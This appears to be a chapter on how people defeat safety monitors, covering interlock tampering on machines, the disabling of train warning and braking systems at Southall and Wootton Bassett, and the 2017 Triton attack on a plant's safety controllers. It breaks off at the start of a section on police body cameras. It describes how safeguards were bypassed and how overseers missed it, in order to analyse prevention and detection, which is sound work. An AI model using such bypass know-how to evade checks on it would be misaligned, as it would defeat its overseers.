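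Bypassing is more attractive when nobody objects. Respondents to the general questionnaire in 2006 estimated that about a third of firms tolerated tampering. Tampering was tolerated at nearly 60 per cent of the 202 machines, which is unsurprising because all of them had a bypassed safeguard. In 45 per cent of the firms nobody discussed the subject, and more than half of the operators were unsure what consequences tampering would have at work or in law.

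In the later survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents knew of at least one case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9 per cent could say there had been none. DGUV compared the two groups.

| | Superiors tolerated bypassing | Superiors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently bypassed safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
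| Accident rate, as DGUV calls it | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Otto describes the link between tolerance, tampering and accidents as statistically significant. Tolerance is plausibly part of the cause, since a worker who expects no reprimand risks less by tampering, but the survey cannot show how much of the difference tolerance explains. The accident rate appears to be the share of respondents who knew of any accident from tampering, not the number of injuries per worker. Many respondents advised several companies, and someone who knows fifty firms is more likely than someone who knows one to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident. The question about superiors also concerned cases in which someone had already defeated a safeguard, so a firm where this never happened could not count as tolerant.

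Company size may also explain some of it. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1 per cent of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 23.1 per cent in large companies. They were also more likely to report that a manager knew about the bypassing. Small firms may have older machines or less money for new ones, which would encourage bypassing regardless of the manager's attitude.

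Even a visible bypass can go unchallenged for years if nobody with authority looks for it or wants to find it. After a British engineering firm was convicted over an injury at a CNC machine, an HSE inspector said that its employees had been dismantling the safety devices for at least two years without challenge. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* reports that she also said regular checks or a look at the machine would have revealed the disabled switch at once.

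Manufacturers' own staff sometimes bypass guards or show customers how to do it. In the later survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had known a manufacturer's employees to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. At 19 of the 202 machines in the earlier study, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the firm how to do it, and in ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. A fitter may have a good reason to run a new machine with its guard open, but operators who watch him learn that it can be done and that an expert finds it acceptable.

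### The order of remedies in ISO 14119

The third edition of ISO 14119, published in September 2024, deals with both the motive and the means for defeating an interlock, and an annex covers how to assess the motive. *Machine safety* (2012), from KANBrief, the newsletter of Germany's commission for workplace safety and standardisation, explains that manufacturers should first design the machine so that workers have little reason to defeat its safeguards, then make defeat difficult, and finally make sure the controls detect it.

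The first step requires a safe mode for every task that workers have to do. For example, if a fitter must watch a tool move with the guard open, the machine can have a setting mode in which it runs slowly and only while he holds down a control. Sometimes a simpler change is enough, such as a larger window, better lighting or a camera inside the machine. Procter, whose company makes guards, recommends asking operators how they will use the machine before designing the guard.

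A safe mode is an authorised change built into the machine. It answers part of the repair objection, because the fitter can open the guard and still be protected. The safe mode replaces the interlock with limits on speed and on how the machine starts, and the interlock returns when the job is over. A bypass usually leaves no protection in place, and somebody has to remember to undo it.

The second step is to make the switch on a guard harder to defeat. A simple magnetic switch may respond to any suitable magnet, but a switch with a coded actuator responds only to the right code. ISO distinguishes three levels of coding, which are low (up to nine codes), medium (10 to 1,000) and high (more than 1,000). An actuator from another machine may well work if only a few codes are in use, but almost certainly won't if there are thousands. Designers can also mount the switch where workers can't see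 or reach it, and attach the switch and actuator with fasteners that ordinary tools can't undo.

These obstacles are meant to stop workers who use everyday objects and common tools. An electrician with time and a wiring diagram could probably get past them. They can also backfire if the designer skipped the first step. Some operators in the British study removed the whole guard, and a better switch does little to discourage that if the guard makes the job impossible.

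The current edition also sets requirements for trapped-key systems. In one arrangement, a worker who enters a dangerous area takes a key with him, and nobody can start the machine until he returns it. This protects him only if there is no other key, and ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the readily available objects for defeating an interlock.

For the third step, detection, the controls can check whether the signals from the guard make sense. If a worker has to open a door to load each part, but the machine has produced fifty parts without the switch registering an open door, somebody has probably bypassed the switch. The controls can then prevent the next cycle from starting. A warning to the manager might be enough in some firms, but it would achieve little where the manager already knows about the bypass.

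The most popular measure in the later German survey, chosen by 72.4 per cent of respondents, was intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine and controls that detect a bypass. A clear commitment from management came next, with 66.9 per cent. Otto argues that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. This is probably right for old machines, which a firm may keep for decades, but it leaves workers dependent on superiors who may gain from the bypass.

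German insurers treat a machine as defective if it gives workers a strong incentive to tamper with its guards. *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, published in Mining Report, says firms should regard such a machine as unsafe and must not operate it. To apply this rule, someone has to decide how strong the incentive is.

### Assessing a bagging machine

Haghighi and colleagues tested a spreadsheet for this purpose, based on the 2013 edition of ISO 14119. One of the machines they tested it on was a bagger with an interlocked access gate, at a 625-employee company that designs and makes equipment. The task was to adjust the speed of the bagger's conveyor, which workers did in manual mode.

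The assessor records the machine, the task, the operating mode and the safeguard, then answers A if workers already bypass the safeguard, B if they do not but have some incentive to, and C if they have no incentive. The answer for the bagger's gate was A.

Next, the assessor marks each of the 72 incentives as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect. Eighteen of them applied at the bagger.

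| Type of incentive | Number | What applied to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics | 5 | Bypassing made the work easier, took less effort, slowed the rate of travel and helped movement; the job was hard to reach |
| Productivity | 9 | The gate meant extra work and took time; workers reached in repeatedly, needed precision and had no suitable mode; they wanted to save time and were under time and financial pressure; late orders reduced profit |
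| Behaviour | 1 | Bypassing had become a habit |
| Machine or safeguard | 1 | The tools or keys for bypassing were available |
| Company | 2 | Management lacked commitment; policies and procedures were inadequate |

The spreadsheet then assigns a level to the probability of bypassing. Answer A gives "High" if at least half of the incentives have a significant effect and "Significant" if fewer than half do. Answer B with at least one incentive gives "Moderate", and answer C gives "Low". The level for the bagger's gate was "High", so at least nine of its 18 incentives must have had a significant effect.

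The list is more useful than the level because managers can use it to decide what to change. The company could address the lack of a suitable mode, the awkward access and the convenience of bypassing by adding a mode for adjusting the conveyor with the gate open, at perhaps a quarter of full speed and only while the worker holds a control. If the speed control is behind the gate, moving it outside might cost even less. Locking away the keys would then make bypassing harder, and supervisors would have to check that workers had stopped doing it. None of these changes would relieve the pressure to deliver orders on time, which managers would have to deal with themselves.

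The levels need more caution because an assessor can give High or Significant only to a safeguard that workers already bypass. These ratings therefore partly describe what has happened instead of predicting it. At another company in the test, workers bypassed the interlock on a large press for inspection and troubleshooting, and it was rated High for that task. For preventive maintenance, there were 40 incentives to bypass the same interlock, but it was rated only Moderate because workers did not yet bypass it for that work. At a paper company, several fixed guards with just two incentives each were rated Significant. A manager who went through the tasks in order of their ratings would therefore deal with those guards before maintenance on the press.

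The ratings also depend on who makes them. Five safety practitioners did the assessments, and Haghighi and colleagues recommend including operators, who know why they open the gate. The practitioners at the bagger's company considered the ratings accurate but were not satisfied with the list of incentives. The practitioner at the paper company doubted that the tool was at all appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing.

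If the bagger's new mode works and nobody bypasses the gate anymore, the answer changes from A to B and the rating falls to Moderate. It can fall to Low only when there is no foreseeable incentive to bypass the gate, a condition that is hard to meet while workers are under pressure to fill orders.

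## Trains run with their warning and braking systems switched off

British trains carry equipment that applies the brakes when a driver makes certain mistakes. The driver is the monitored party, and the train company is the overseer that has to keep the equipment working. Like factory workers, crews are under pressure to keep going, but railway rules also let them disconnect the equipment from the brakes in some circumstances, which is called isolation. A fatal collision at Southall in 1997 followed a permitted isolation, and in 2015 a steam train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett after an isolation that broke the rules.

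### How the two systems work

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) checks that the driver is paying attention. A magnet between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, sets off a horn in the cab if the signal is at caution (yellow) or danger (red). The driver must press a button to show that he has noticed. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), the official report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives the timings for the steam locomotive involved. Its driver had 2.7 seconds to respond. If he took longer, the brakes came on and stayed on for at least 59 seconds after he pressed the button. The railway's Rule Book required him to stop the train and call the signaller.

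AWS doesn't check what the driver does after he presses the button to acknowledge a warning, so he can carry on towards a red signal at full speed. The same horn also warns of some speed restrictions, so he has to look outside to find out what it means.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway installed widely in the years after Southall, closes part of this gap. Equipment at the signal brakes the train if it passes a red, whatever the driver does. Sensors on the approach trigger the brakes earlier if the train is going too fast.

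AWS and TPWS both apply the brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs along the train. The valve that releases the air also opens if it loses power, which puts the train into a safe state. But a faulty unit can hold the train on a line that other trains need, so crews have a way to isolate it. On the steam locomotive this was a small tap, the AWS isolating cock. Opening the tap locked the valve, so neither system could apply the brakes.

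The isolating cock was meant to be used with a second cock, which shut down the horn and displays. A driver who used both could see that he had no protection. If the crew opened only the isolating cock, the horn still sounded and the displays looked normal.

### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western Trains express from Swansea to London Paddington passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured. The government appointed John Uff, a barrister and professor of engineering law, to hold a public inquiry.

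The AWS in the express's leading cab had developed a fault, and staff had isolated it so that the train could run. Since April 1978 British Rail had banned trains from entering service with their AWS isolated, except for some in the south of England, where the ban came in over the next two years. The rules were looser about equipment that failed during the day's work, and allowed the express to continue at its normal speed, up to 125 mph, with one driver and nobody to watch the signals with him.

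The train also carried a more advanced system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), but it was switched off that day. ATP continuously monitors the train's speed and brakes if the driver fails to slow down for a signal. Great Western was still treating ATP as a trial and did not make sure that every train had a driver qualified to use it.

The driver contributed to the accident by passing two caution signals without slowing down and braking only when he saw the red. Because the AWS was isolated, no horn sounded at either caution signal, and the brakes did not come on when he failed to respond. A working AWS would probably have prevented the collision, although a driver can press the button without taking in the signal. ATP would have stopped the train without any action from him. A court later fined Great Western £1.5 million because the company had no system to prevent high-speed trains from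 making long journeys without a working AWS.

### Wootton Bassett, 2015

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive *Tangmere* was pulling 13 coaches from Bristol towards Southend. Its driver and fireman worked for the West Coast Railway Company, which runs charter trains. Condensation and drifting exhaust obscured the view through the windscreen, so the driver leaned out of the side window, where it was harder to hear the AWS horn or see the light that flashed with it.

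At about 17:24, at 59 mph, the train crossed a magnet that warned of a temporary speed limit of 85 mph. The train's own limit was 75 mph, so the driver didn't need to slow down, only to press the button. He took too long, 4.1 seconds, and the brakes came on. He indicated this to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The driver knew that the rules required him to stop, but a steam train takes a long time to get going again, and he expected that stopping would delay other trains.

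Before the brakes released, the train crossed the magnet for a yellow caution signal and the horn sounded again. This time the driver pressed the button within half a second. He thought he had received only one warning, for the speed limit, and he never saw the signal because he was attending to the brakes. Track staff had put the speed limit's warning board between the signal and its magnet, which the rules prohibit, and this may have added to the confusion.

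The next signal, about 2,000 metres further on, was red. The train passed the first TPWS speed sensor at 52 mph, below the 65 mph that would have triggered it. It passed the second at about 53 mph, above its limit of 45 mph. TPWS triggered a brake demand, but the cock was still open, so the brakes did not apply. The driver then saw the red signal and braked, probably no more than 230 metres before it. The train stopped across a busy main-line junction. RAIB calculated that it was about 550 metres past the signal, while ORR (2016), the prosecution summary of the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates railway safety, gives the distance as almost 700 metres.

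A passenger train from Swansea to Paddington had gone through the junction about 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. Based on RAIB's figures for its brakes, the steam train took roughly another half minute to reach the track the other train had used. Nobody was hurt.

After the train stopped, the driver told the signaller that the previous signal had been green. The signaller treated the signal as faulty and let him drive on to Swindon. The fireman had meanwhile closed the cock on his own initiative. Engineers found nothing wrong with the signal, and the signalling system's records showed that it had been yellow.

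### What the open cock changed

RAIB calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have passed the red signal, but by 420 metres instead of 550. It would have blocked part of the junction but stopped about 50 metres short of the line that the Swansea train had used, so the two could not have collided. However, RAIB also found that a train whose brakes only just met the standard would have stopped across that line if it had triggered TPWS at the second sensor at 55 mph.

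The bypass had a greater effect a minute earlier, when AWS first applied the brakes with the red signal still more than two kilometres ahead. At the braking rate RAIB estimated, the train would have needed about one kilometre to stop from 59 mph. If the crew had left the cock closed and obeyed the Rule Book, the train would have stopped well before the red signal, even though the driver had missed the yellow one.

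Opening the cock probably also helped cause the driver's mistake, because he was concentrating on releasing the brakes when he passed the yellow signal. The bypass itself was part of the reason danger was more frequent during it (r was above 1 in the earlier arithmetic). The cock had been open for only about two minutes when the train stopped, so the bypass would hardly show in a record of hours in bypass.

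Neither man fully understood that opening the cock disabled TPWS as well as AWS. They wanted to cancel the result of one late response to a warning that did not affect their speed, but they also removed the protection at every red signal until somebody closed the cock again.

### How the bypass became routine

The crew's actions were not unusual on *Tangmere*. An earlier crew had opened the same cock twice that day in a depot at Bristol. Some people who worked on the locomotive denied that this was accepted practice, while others said it happened anywhere from two or three times in several years to nearly every journey. West Coast could supply data from the locomotive's recorder for only three earlier days on the main line, and crews had bypassed AWS on two of them while carrying passengers. Nobody knew why the company had kept the data for those days, so the days may not have been typical.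 RAIB still concluded that the practice was frequent and that some crews had almost certainly come to accept it.

The warning horn was hard to hear, which gave crews a reason to switch the system off. It produced 90 to 95 decibels, and RAIB measured up to 91 decibels of background noise in the cab of another steam locomotive. Later standards require a warning to be at least 6 decibels louder than its surroundings. The engineer who checked the installation in 2003 wrote that the horn was not loud enough in some driving conditions, yet he certified it as meeting the standard. Crews complained, and in 2013 the maintenance company moved the horn closer to the driver, but drivers kept missing it. The brakes therefore often came on when a driver had not heard the warning, even if he was watching the line carefully.

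The same engineer accepted a cock within the crew's reach because, according to his records, steam locomotives normally carried an inspector in the cab and the cock had a wire seal. By 2015 West Coast no longer sent an inspector on every steam train, and the seal was no longer effective. The standard he was applying required only that the driver could not reach the isolating device from his driving position, and did not account for a fireman opening it for him.

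### Prosecution and regulation

ORR, which prosecuted West Coast, found that the company lacked proper procedures, training and monitoring to stop staff from deliberately misusing TPWS. It also found that the driver had told a colleague to turn the system off. The court fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a suspended prison sentence.

When the regulator inspected West Coast in 2011, before the incident, it found that the company's arrangements for managing drivers were "ad hoc and un-coordinated" and ordered improvements, which the company made. When the regulator renewed the company's safety certificate in 2013, its lead assessor found no weaknesses in the safety management system. Renewals focus on management systems and on what has changed since the last certificate, so an assessor could easily miss a habit that showed only in the cab or in recorder data that nobody was reading.

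After the incident, ORR considered revoking the certificate. Then in October 2015, near Doncaster, another West Coast fireman bypassed a TPWS brake application to save time. The company had been under investigation for seven months by then, so evidently not everyone in its cabs feared being caught. In February 2016 ORR banned the company from the main line over continuing safety concerns, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016). It lifted the ban in late March.

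### Permitted and unpermitted isolation

Seven people died at Southall, where the isolation was permitted. The forbidden isolation at Wootton Bassett hurt nobody, but that was largely luck, because the other train had already gone. Two cases can't show which kind of isolation is more dangerous. Even though the isolation at Southall was permitted, the train still needed some other protection against a driver's mistake while its AWS was isolated, and the rules did not require any.

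Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that trains passed signals at danger more than 500 times a year around the time of the inquiries into Southall and the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31 people. Most of these errors did not lead to a crash, but a company could not rely on a driver to avoid them while his Automatic Warning System (AWS) was off.

A permitted isolation can still be safer if the driver has to stop and report the fault, because the signaller then knows about it and managers can slow the train, put a second person in the cab or take the train out of service. The crew at Wootton Bassett told nobody, so nobody could take these precautions. Their AWS was also working, and they opened the cock because the AWS had applied the brakes.

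By 2015 the Rule Book had closed much of the gap that Southall exposed. A driver was not allowed to take a train into passenger service with AWS isolated or with a broken seal on the isolating cock. Once in service, he could isolate AWS only if it was defective or could not work with the track equipment. He had to stop and call the signaller first, and the train could continue only under certain conditions. These limits answer the repair objection reasonably well because they let a train with a faulty unit keep moving under restrictions. But they work only if the crew reports the isolation or someone else can discover it.

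### Seals, recorders and a second person

The seal on the isolating cock was supposed to show if anyone had secretly operated it. The examiner who prepared *Tangmere* said he had fitted a numbered red plastic seal. The firemen of both crews said there was no seal when they opened the cock, and most other crew members had never seen one there. Nobody had written down the seal numbers. When the examiner later found two broken seals in the cab, investigators could not tell when anyone had broken them.

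Staff also had a legitimate reason to break the seals, because they had to open the cock when another locomotive pulled *Tangmere*. A missing seal therefore aroused no suspicion. RAIB thought the company might have caught some of the bypasses if it had used traceable seals and asked why each missing seal had been broken.

The locomotive's data recorder could have provided better evidence. The channel that monitored the cock had not worked since at least April 2014, but RAIB could still find bypasses from the other channels, which showed when the brakes had released despite an AWS brake demand. Industry guidance recommended analysing at least one recording in each driver's assessment cycle, but West Coast looked at recordings only after accidents and incidents, so crews had little reason to expect that a recording would reveal a bypass.

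A second person in the cab can help by watching for signals and, if he is free to refuse the driver's instructions, by objecting to a bypass. British Rail sent a traction inspector on every steam train, partly to keep discipline in the cab. West Coast ended the practice because it considered its drivers experienced, and a 2012 risk assessment concluded that the driver could do the inspector's job himself. Another operator of steam trains kept its inspectors. Witnesses told RAIB that crews were unlikely to have misused the cock in front of an inspector. The fireman was also in the cab, but he was busy with the fire and took instructions from the driver, so he made the bypass easier.

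The official responses to both accidents addressed more than the isolation of warning and braking systems. In March 2000, the transport minister Lord Macdonald told the House of Lords that the Health and Safety Commission was preparing an action plan for Uff's recommendations (Hansard, 2000). After Wootton Bassett, RAIB asked West Coast to review its safety management and culture, improve the way drivers learned their routes and maintain its data recorders. Its two other recommendations covered the risks of steam trains in general and the design of temporary speed restrictions.

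Adopting all five recommendations took more than three years. In a letter to RAIB, Stewart (2017), the ORR official who tracked them, listed three as implemented. Stewart (2018) reported that the fourth had been implemented, and Stewart (2019) reported the same of the last.

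## The 2017 Triton attack on a plant's emergency shutdown system

In 2017 hackers put malware on the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Factory workers and train crews who disable a monitor usually do it to get on with their jobs, but these hackers were outsiders who reached the safety system through the company's computer network. Investigators called the malware Triton, after the Triconex safety controllers it attacked. It was the first publicly known malware aimed at a system of this kind.

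### Sensors, controller and valves

A refinery's ordinary controls keep temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system monitors the same process and, if it becomes dangerous, shuts it down without waiting for a person to agree. Sensors take readings, a controller compares them with limits engineers have set, and valves or circuit breakers carry out the shutdown. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes its limit, the controller might cut the heating and close the vessel's feed valve.

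Each plant's engineers set the limits after studying what could go wrong there, so two plants with the same controller will program it differently. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how the Triconex controller guards against its own faults. Three processors run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the controller treats that processor as faulty and takes it out of service. If all three processors fail or the power goes out, the outputs can go to a preset safe position.

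### Why the safety controller should be separate

Engineers keep the safety controller separate from the ordinary controls so that one fault cannot disable both. If a single computer ran a boiler and guarded it against overpressure, a crash could both let the pressure rise and prevent the shutdown.

Separation also makes tampering harder. To cause an explosion, an attacker usually has to push the process into a dangerous state and stop the safety system from responding. If both controllers share a network, one break-in may be enough to do both. If the safety controller has its own network, the attacker has to break in twice, and may have to be in the building the second time.

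Many plants connect their safety and control networks to save on wiring and support, and to let operators see the safety sensors' readings on their usual screens. The industry's main safety standards permitted a shared network, according to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018), by two analysts from the consultancy ARC. One compromise is a firewall that lets readings out of the safety network but blocks incoming commands and new programs. Engineers then have to walk to a workstation inside the safety network to change anything. This is a small inconvenience, since safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones. A completely separate network protects the safety controller better, but operators lose useful readings.

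### Two shutdowns

Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a joint venture founded by Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical. The hackers were inside its network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study based on public reports. They got into the office computers through a badly configured firewall, then moved to the network that ran the plant. There they reached an engineering workstation, which engineers use to program the safety controllers.

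On a Saturday evening in June, a Triconex controller shut down part of the plant. E&E News, which published the fullest account, reports that everything else seemed to be working normally. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. Nobody checked for a cyberattack. The engineers attributed the shutdown to a malfunction, and the plant restarted after about a week.

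The laboratory may have had little to find. Idaho National Laboratory notes that Triton ran only in the controller's working memory, so restarting the controller removed it. If the version used in June also ran only in working memory, disconnecting the controller would have erased the evidence.

At 7:43 pm on Friday 4 August, the safety system stopped the plant again. This time the malware had affected six controllers. The engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant, but they searched more widely than in June and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Saudi Aramco sent a team that included Julian Gutmanis, a cybersecurity specialist. At first the team could not rule out an insider. Then Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. They allowed a remote attacker to read and rewrite the code in the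 safety controllers.

Gutmanis later called the June investigation "a missed opportunity", according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). He also said the plant's network had been secure on paper. The weak point was the badly configured boundary between the office and plant networks.

Removing the hackers was difficult. They noticed the investigation and deleted traces of Triton from the workstations. When the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones, they found a way to intercept the codes. Petro Rabigh eventually hired the US security company FireEye to clean up its systems.

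### What the attackers could have done

An attacker who controls a safety system can make it stop the plant for no reason or keep it from stopping the plant when it should. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton to do the second, so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. Analysts in *Chemical Processing* had reached a similar conclusion before the charges became public, pointing out that anyone who only wanted to halt production could do it more easily through the ordinary controls.

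Gutmanis thought the worst result would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. The hackers had also got into the plant's ordinary controls, so they may have had the access to both systems that they needed to cause this. However, Dragos thought deliberate destruction was the less likely outcome of such an attack, because the attackers would need detailed knowledge of the process and would have to find a place where no mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, would prevent the damage. Dragos never saw the part of Triton that held the replacement program, so it could not determine what the attackers intended to change.

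### The key switch

The Triconex controller has a switch on its front panel operated by a physical key. In the "run" position, the controller carries out its safety program and does not accept changes to it. In the "program" position, it accepts a new one. An engineer making an authorised change should turn the key to "program", load the new version, then turn the key back to "run" and remove it.

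A physical key is a good limit on changes to the controller because it is so simple. A hacker on another continent can steal a password but can't turn a key in a locked cabinet. Repairs are still possible, as long as someone is at the controller when they begin.

At Petro Rabigh, key switches on the safety controllers were set to "program" while the plant was running, and the hackers could overwrite only controllers with the switch in that position. Idaho National Laboratory implies that the hackers themselves turned the switches to "program" on 4 August, which is hard to reconcile with a remote attack. E&E News and the ARC analysts both say the switches had been left in that position.

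A safety controller with its key left in the program position still protects the plant against ordinary accidents, unlike a factory guard with a bypassed interlock, so staff are unlikely to notice a difference. Leaving the key there also saves engineers a walk to the cabinet before the next change, which may be why they did it. An alarm on the operators' screens could remind them to turn the key back. The ARC analysts thought there probably should have been one, whereas Idaho National Laboratory lists such alarms among the signs that staff could have noticed. If the plant had such alarms, they did not lead anyone to turn the keys back in time.

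Schneider says that Triton would have failed if the plant had followed its advice about the key, and the ARC analysts thought this very likely. They are probably right about the attack as it happened, but the hackers had been in the network for months and could have waited for the next authorised change. If engineers turned the key to program six times a year for two hours each time, the controller would be open to change for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.14 per cent. The key would then protect very well against an intruder who arrived at a random moment, but much less well against one who was already on the engineering workstation and could wait for the key to be turned.

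The key could keep Triton out of a controller, but turning it back after an infection would not have removed the malware. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the hackers could communicate with an infected controller whatever position its key was in.

### The manufacturer's five conditions

Schneider argued that its other customers were in no imminent danger because an attacker could load Triton only if five conditions all held. Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* (2018) lists the conditions.

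| Condition | Choice of the plant or flaw in the product |
|---|---|
| The controller is an older Tricon with a model 3008 main processor and firmware 10.0 to 10.4 | Flaw in the product, though the plant chose to keep that version |
| The attacker can reach the safety network, on site or remotely | Choice of the plant |
| The attacker has access to the engineering workstation or another machine on that network | Choice of the plant |
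| The key switch is in program | Choice of the plant |
| The key stays in program long enough for the attack | Choice of the plant |

The attack was easier than the list suggests, because some of the five conditions overlap. Anyone with access to a machine on the safety network has already reached the network, and a key that stays in the program position is already in it. The conditions amount to about three barriers: the firmware, the network and the key. The same plant was responsible for all three, so they were more likely to fail together than independent barriers would be.

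Schneider also had a stake in how people divided the blame. In December 2017 its director of cybersecurity, Andy Kling, said the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product, and Dragos agreed. SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* reports that Schneider later withdrew this claim. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), from the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, lists two flaws, one of which could give an attacker the controller's highest level of access.

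The plant could have been running newer firmware. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, dates version 10.5.0 to August 2009, eight years before the attack, and ICS-CERT does not list that version as affected. But investigators discovered the two flaws only after the attack, so they could not have been Petro Rabigh's reason to update. Updating a safety controller also has risks. A security executive told Automation World that patching such devices as quickly as office computers could have catastrophic consequences.

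Dragos described another weakness that is not on Schneider's list. Programs for older safety controllers typically came with two built-in accounts that users could not remove. The accounts ensured that an administrator could always get in during an emergency, but a reasonably skilled outsider could also find and use them. Schneider removed these accounts from newer models and made the controller and the workstation verify each other's identity.

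### How the controller exposed the attack

FireEye found that the August shutdown began when the program code in the controller's redundant processors failed a validation check. The copies did not match, so the controller went into its safe state and stopped the plant. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the hackers caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. In Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017), Kling says that without the shutdown the malware could have stayed on the system for years.

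Engineers build this kind of redundancy mainly to catch random faults, such as an electrical disturbance that changes one bit in one processor's memory. It detects tampering only if the copies end up different, so it would miss an attacker who changed all three in the same way. The check exposed Triton because of a mistake that the hackers might have corrected in a later version.

A stronger check would compare the controller's program with a trusted copy that the attacker cannot reach. Lampson called for a similar check in 1990.

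### Failing to a safe state

Petro Rabigh's controllers shut down the plant because of an internal fault, even though the process they monitored was in no danger. This is the right design if stopping is safer than running without protection. The podcast Darknet Diaries compares losing the safety system to losing the brakes on a car. On British trains, by contrast, a crew could isolate a faulty warning system and carry on, as happened on the express before the Southall crash.

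A system that fails to a safe state is harder to disable secretly. Hackers who wanted to remove the plant's protection unnoticed had to alter the controllers without error, because a mistake would stop the plant and might lead someone to investigate. But the same design helps an attacker who only wants to disrupt production, because he can do so by making a controller fail. Dragos considered a plant shutdown the easiest and most likely result of an attack on a safety system.

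Gutmanis said that each shutdown lasted about a week, while Idaho National Laboratory gives seven days for the first and ten for the second. The laboratory estimates that the ten-day shutdown cost about $938,000 in revenue, but this is almost certainly far too low. According to Argaam, a Saudi financial news service, Petro Rabigh's revenue in 2017 was 34.2 billion riyals. Ten days of that would be about 937 million riyals, or $250 million. The laboratory probably misread a figure in thousands of riyals as dollars.

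Even $250 million is more like an upper limit than an estimate. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, and the company could have sold existing stock or made up some of the lost output later. The company still earned a profit of 1.42 billion riyals that year. The two shutdowns were costly, but an explosion could have been much worse. One at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

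The June shutdown also shows that a safe state only gives people time to find out what is wrong. The engineers used that time to look for a mechanical or electrical fault, then restarted the plant with the hackers still in its network. After an unexplained fault in a safety controller, a plant could require someone to check the controller's program against a trusted copy before restarting. This check would lengthen some shutdowns caused by ordinary faults, and managers losing millions of dollars a day would be under pressure to skip it.

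### Attribution and charges

Iran was an early suspect because it was a rival of Saudi Arabia and hackers linked to its government had attacked Saudi oil companies before. In October 2018, FireEye connected the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. FireEye had traced some of the attackers' activity to an internet address registered to the institute. It had high confidence that the institute was involved but no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

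E&E News reports that in 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the institute for its part in building the malware. In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the Justice Department made the charges public on 24 March 2022. He is charged with conspiracy to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, which each carry up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. The State Department offered $10 million for information about him.

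The indictment also alleges that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

### Changes in practice

Much of the advice that followed the attack was already in Schneider's manuals. The company again told customers to isolate the safety network, lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave the controllers' key switches in the program position, and show operators an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in an alert, also advised removing the key and keeping it somewhere secure. For plants that need to send data from the safety system to the ordinary controls, FireEye recommended a one-way gateway so that no data can travel back.

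Schneider also began to offer a service closer to the stronger check described above. Customers collect data from their controllers and send it to the company, which looks for Triton and reports what it finds. This gives a plant evidence from someone outside its network, but the service detects only Triton, not every unauthorised change. From February 2019, customers needed a support contract to use it. Schneider also urged them to upgrade to a newer controller, the Tricon CX.

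Newer controllers have also had flaws. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B* (2021) describes faults in later Triconex modules that could make a module reset if it received malformed messages while the key was in the program position. Schneider rated these faults low in severity. CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure Control Expert, EcoStruxure Process Expert, and Modicon M340, M580* (2024) lists safety controllers from another Schneider product line among the affected equipment.

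The advice about keys has hardly changed since 2017. CISA's *Schneider Electric Modicon M340, MC80, and Momentum Unity M1E & EcoStruxure* (2024, updated June 2026) concerns ordinary controllers, but its general recommendations also cover safety systems. They still include keeping every controller in a locked cabinet and never leaving it in program mode.

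## Police body cameras that officers can switch off

A police body camera is a video camera that an officer wears on his uniform. It counts as a safety monitor because it makes a record, although it cannot stop him from hitting or shooting anyone. Police forces buy body cameras partly because they hope officers will use less force if they expect someone to see the record. The officer is the monitored party, and the overseer is his police force or the government that directs it. In many forces the officer also decides when to record. Unlike a factory worker who defeats an interlock, an officer with this discretion breaks no rule by leaving his camera off.

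A recording can restrain an officer only if it exists and reaches someone who will act on it. Several people can prevent that.

| Point of control | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
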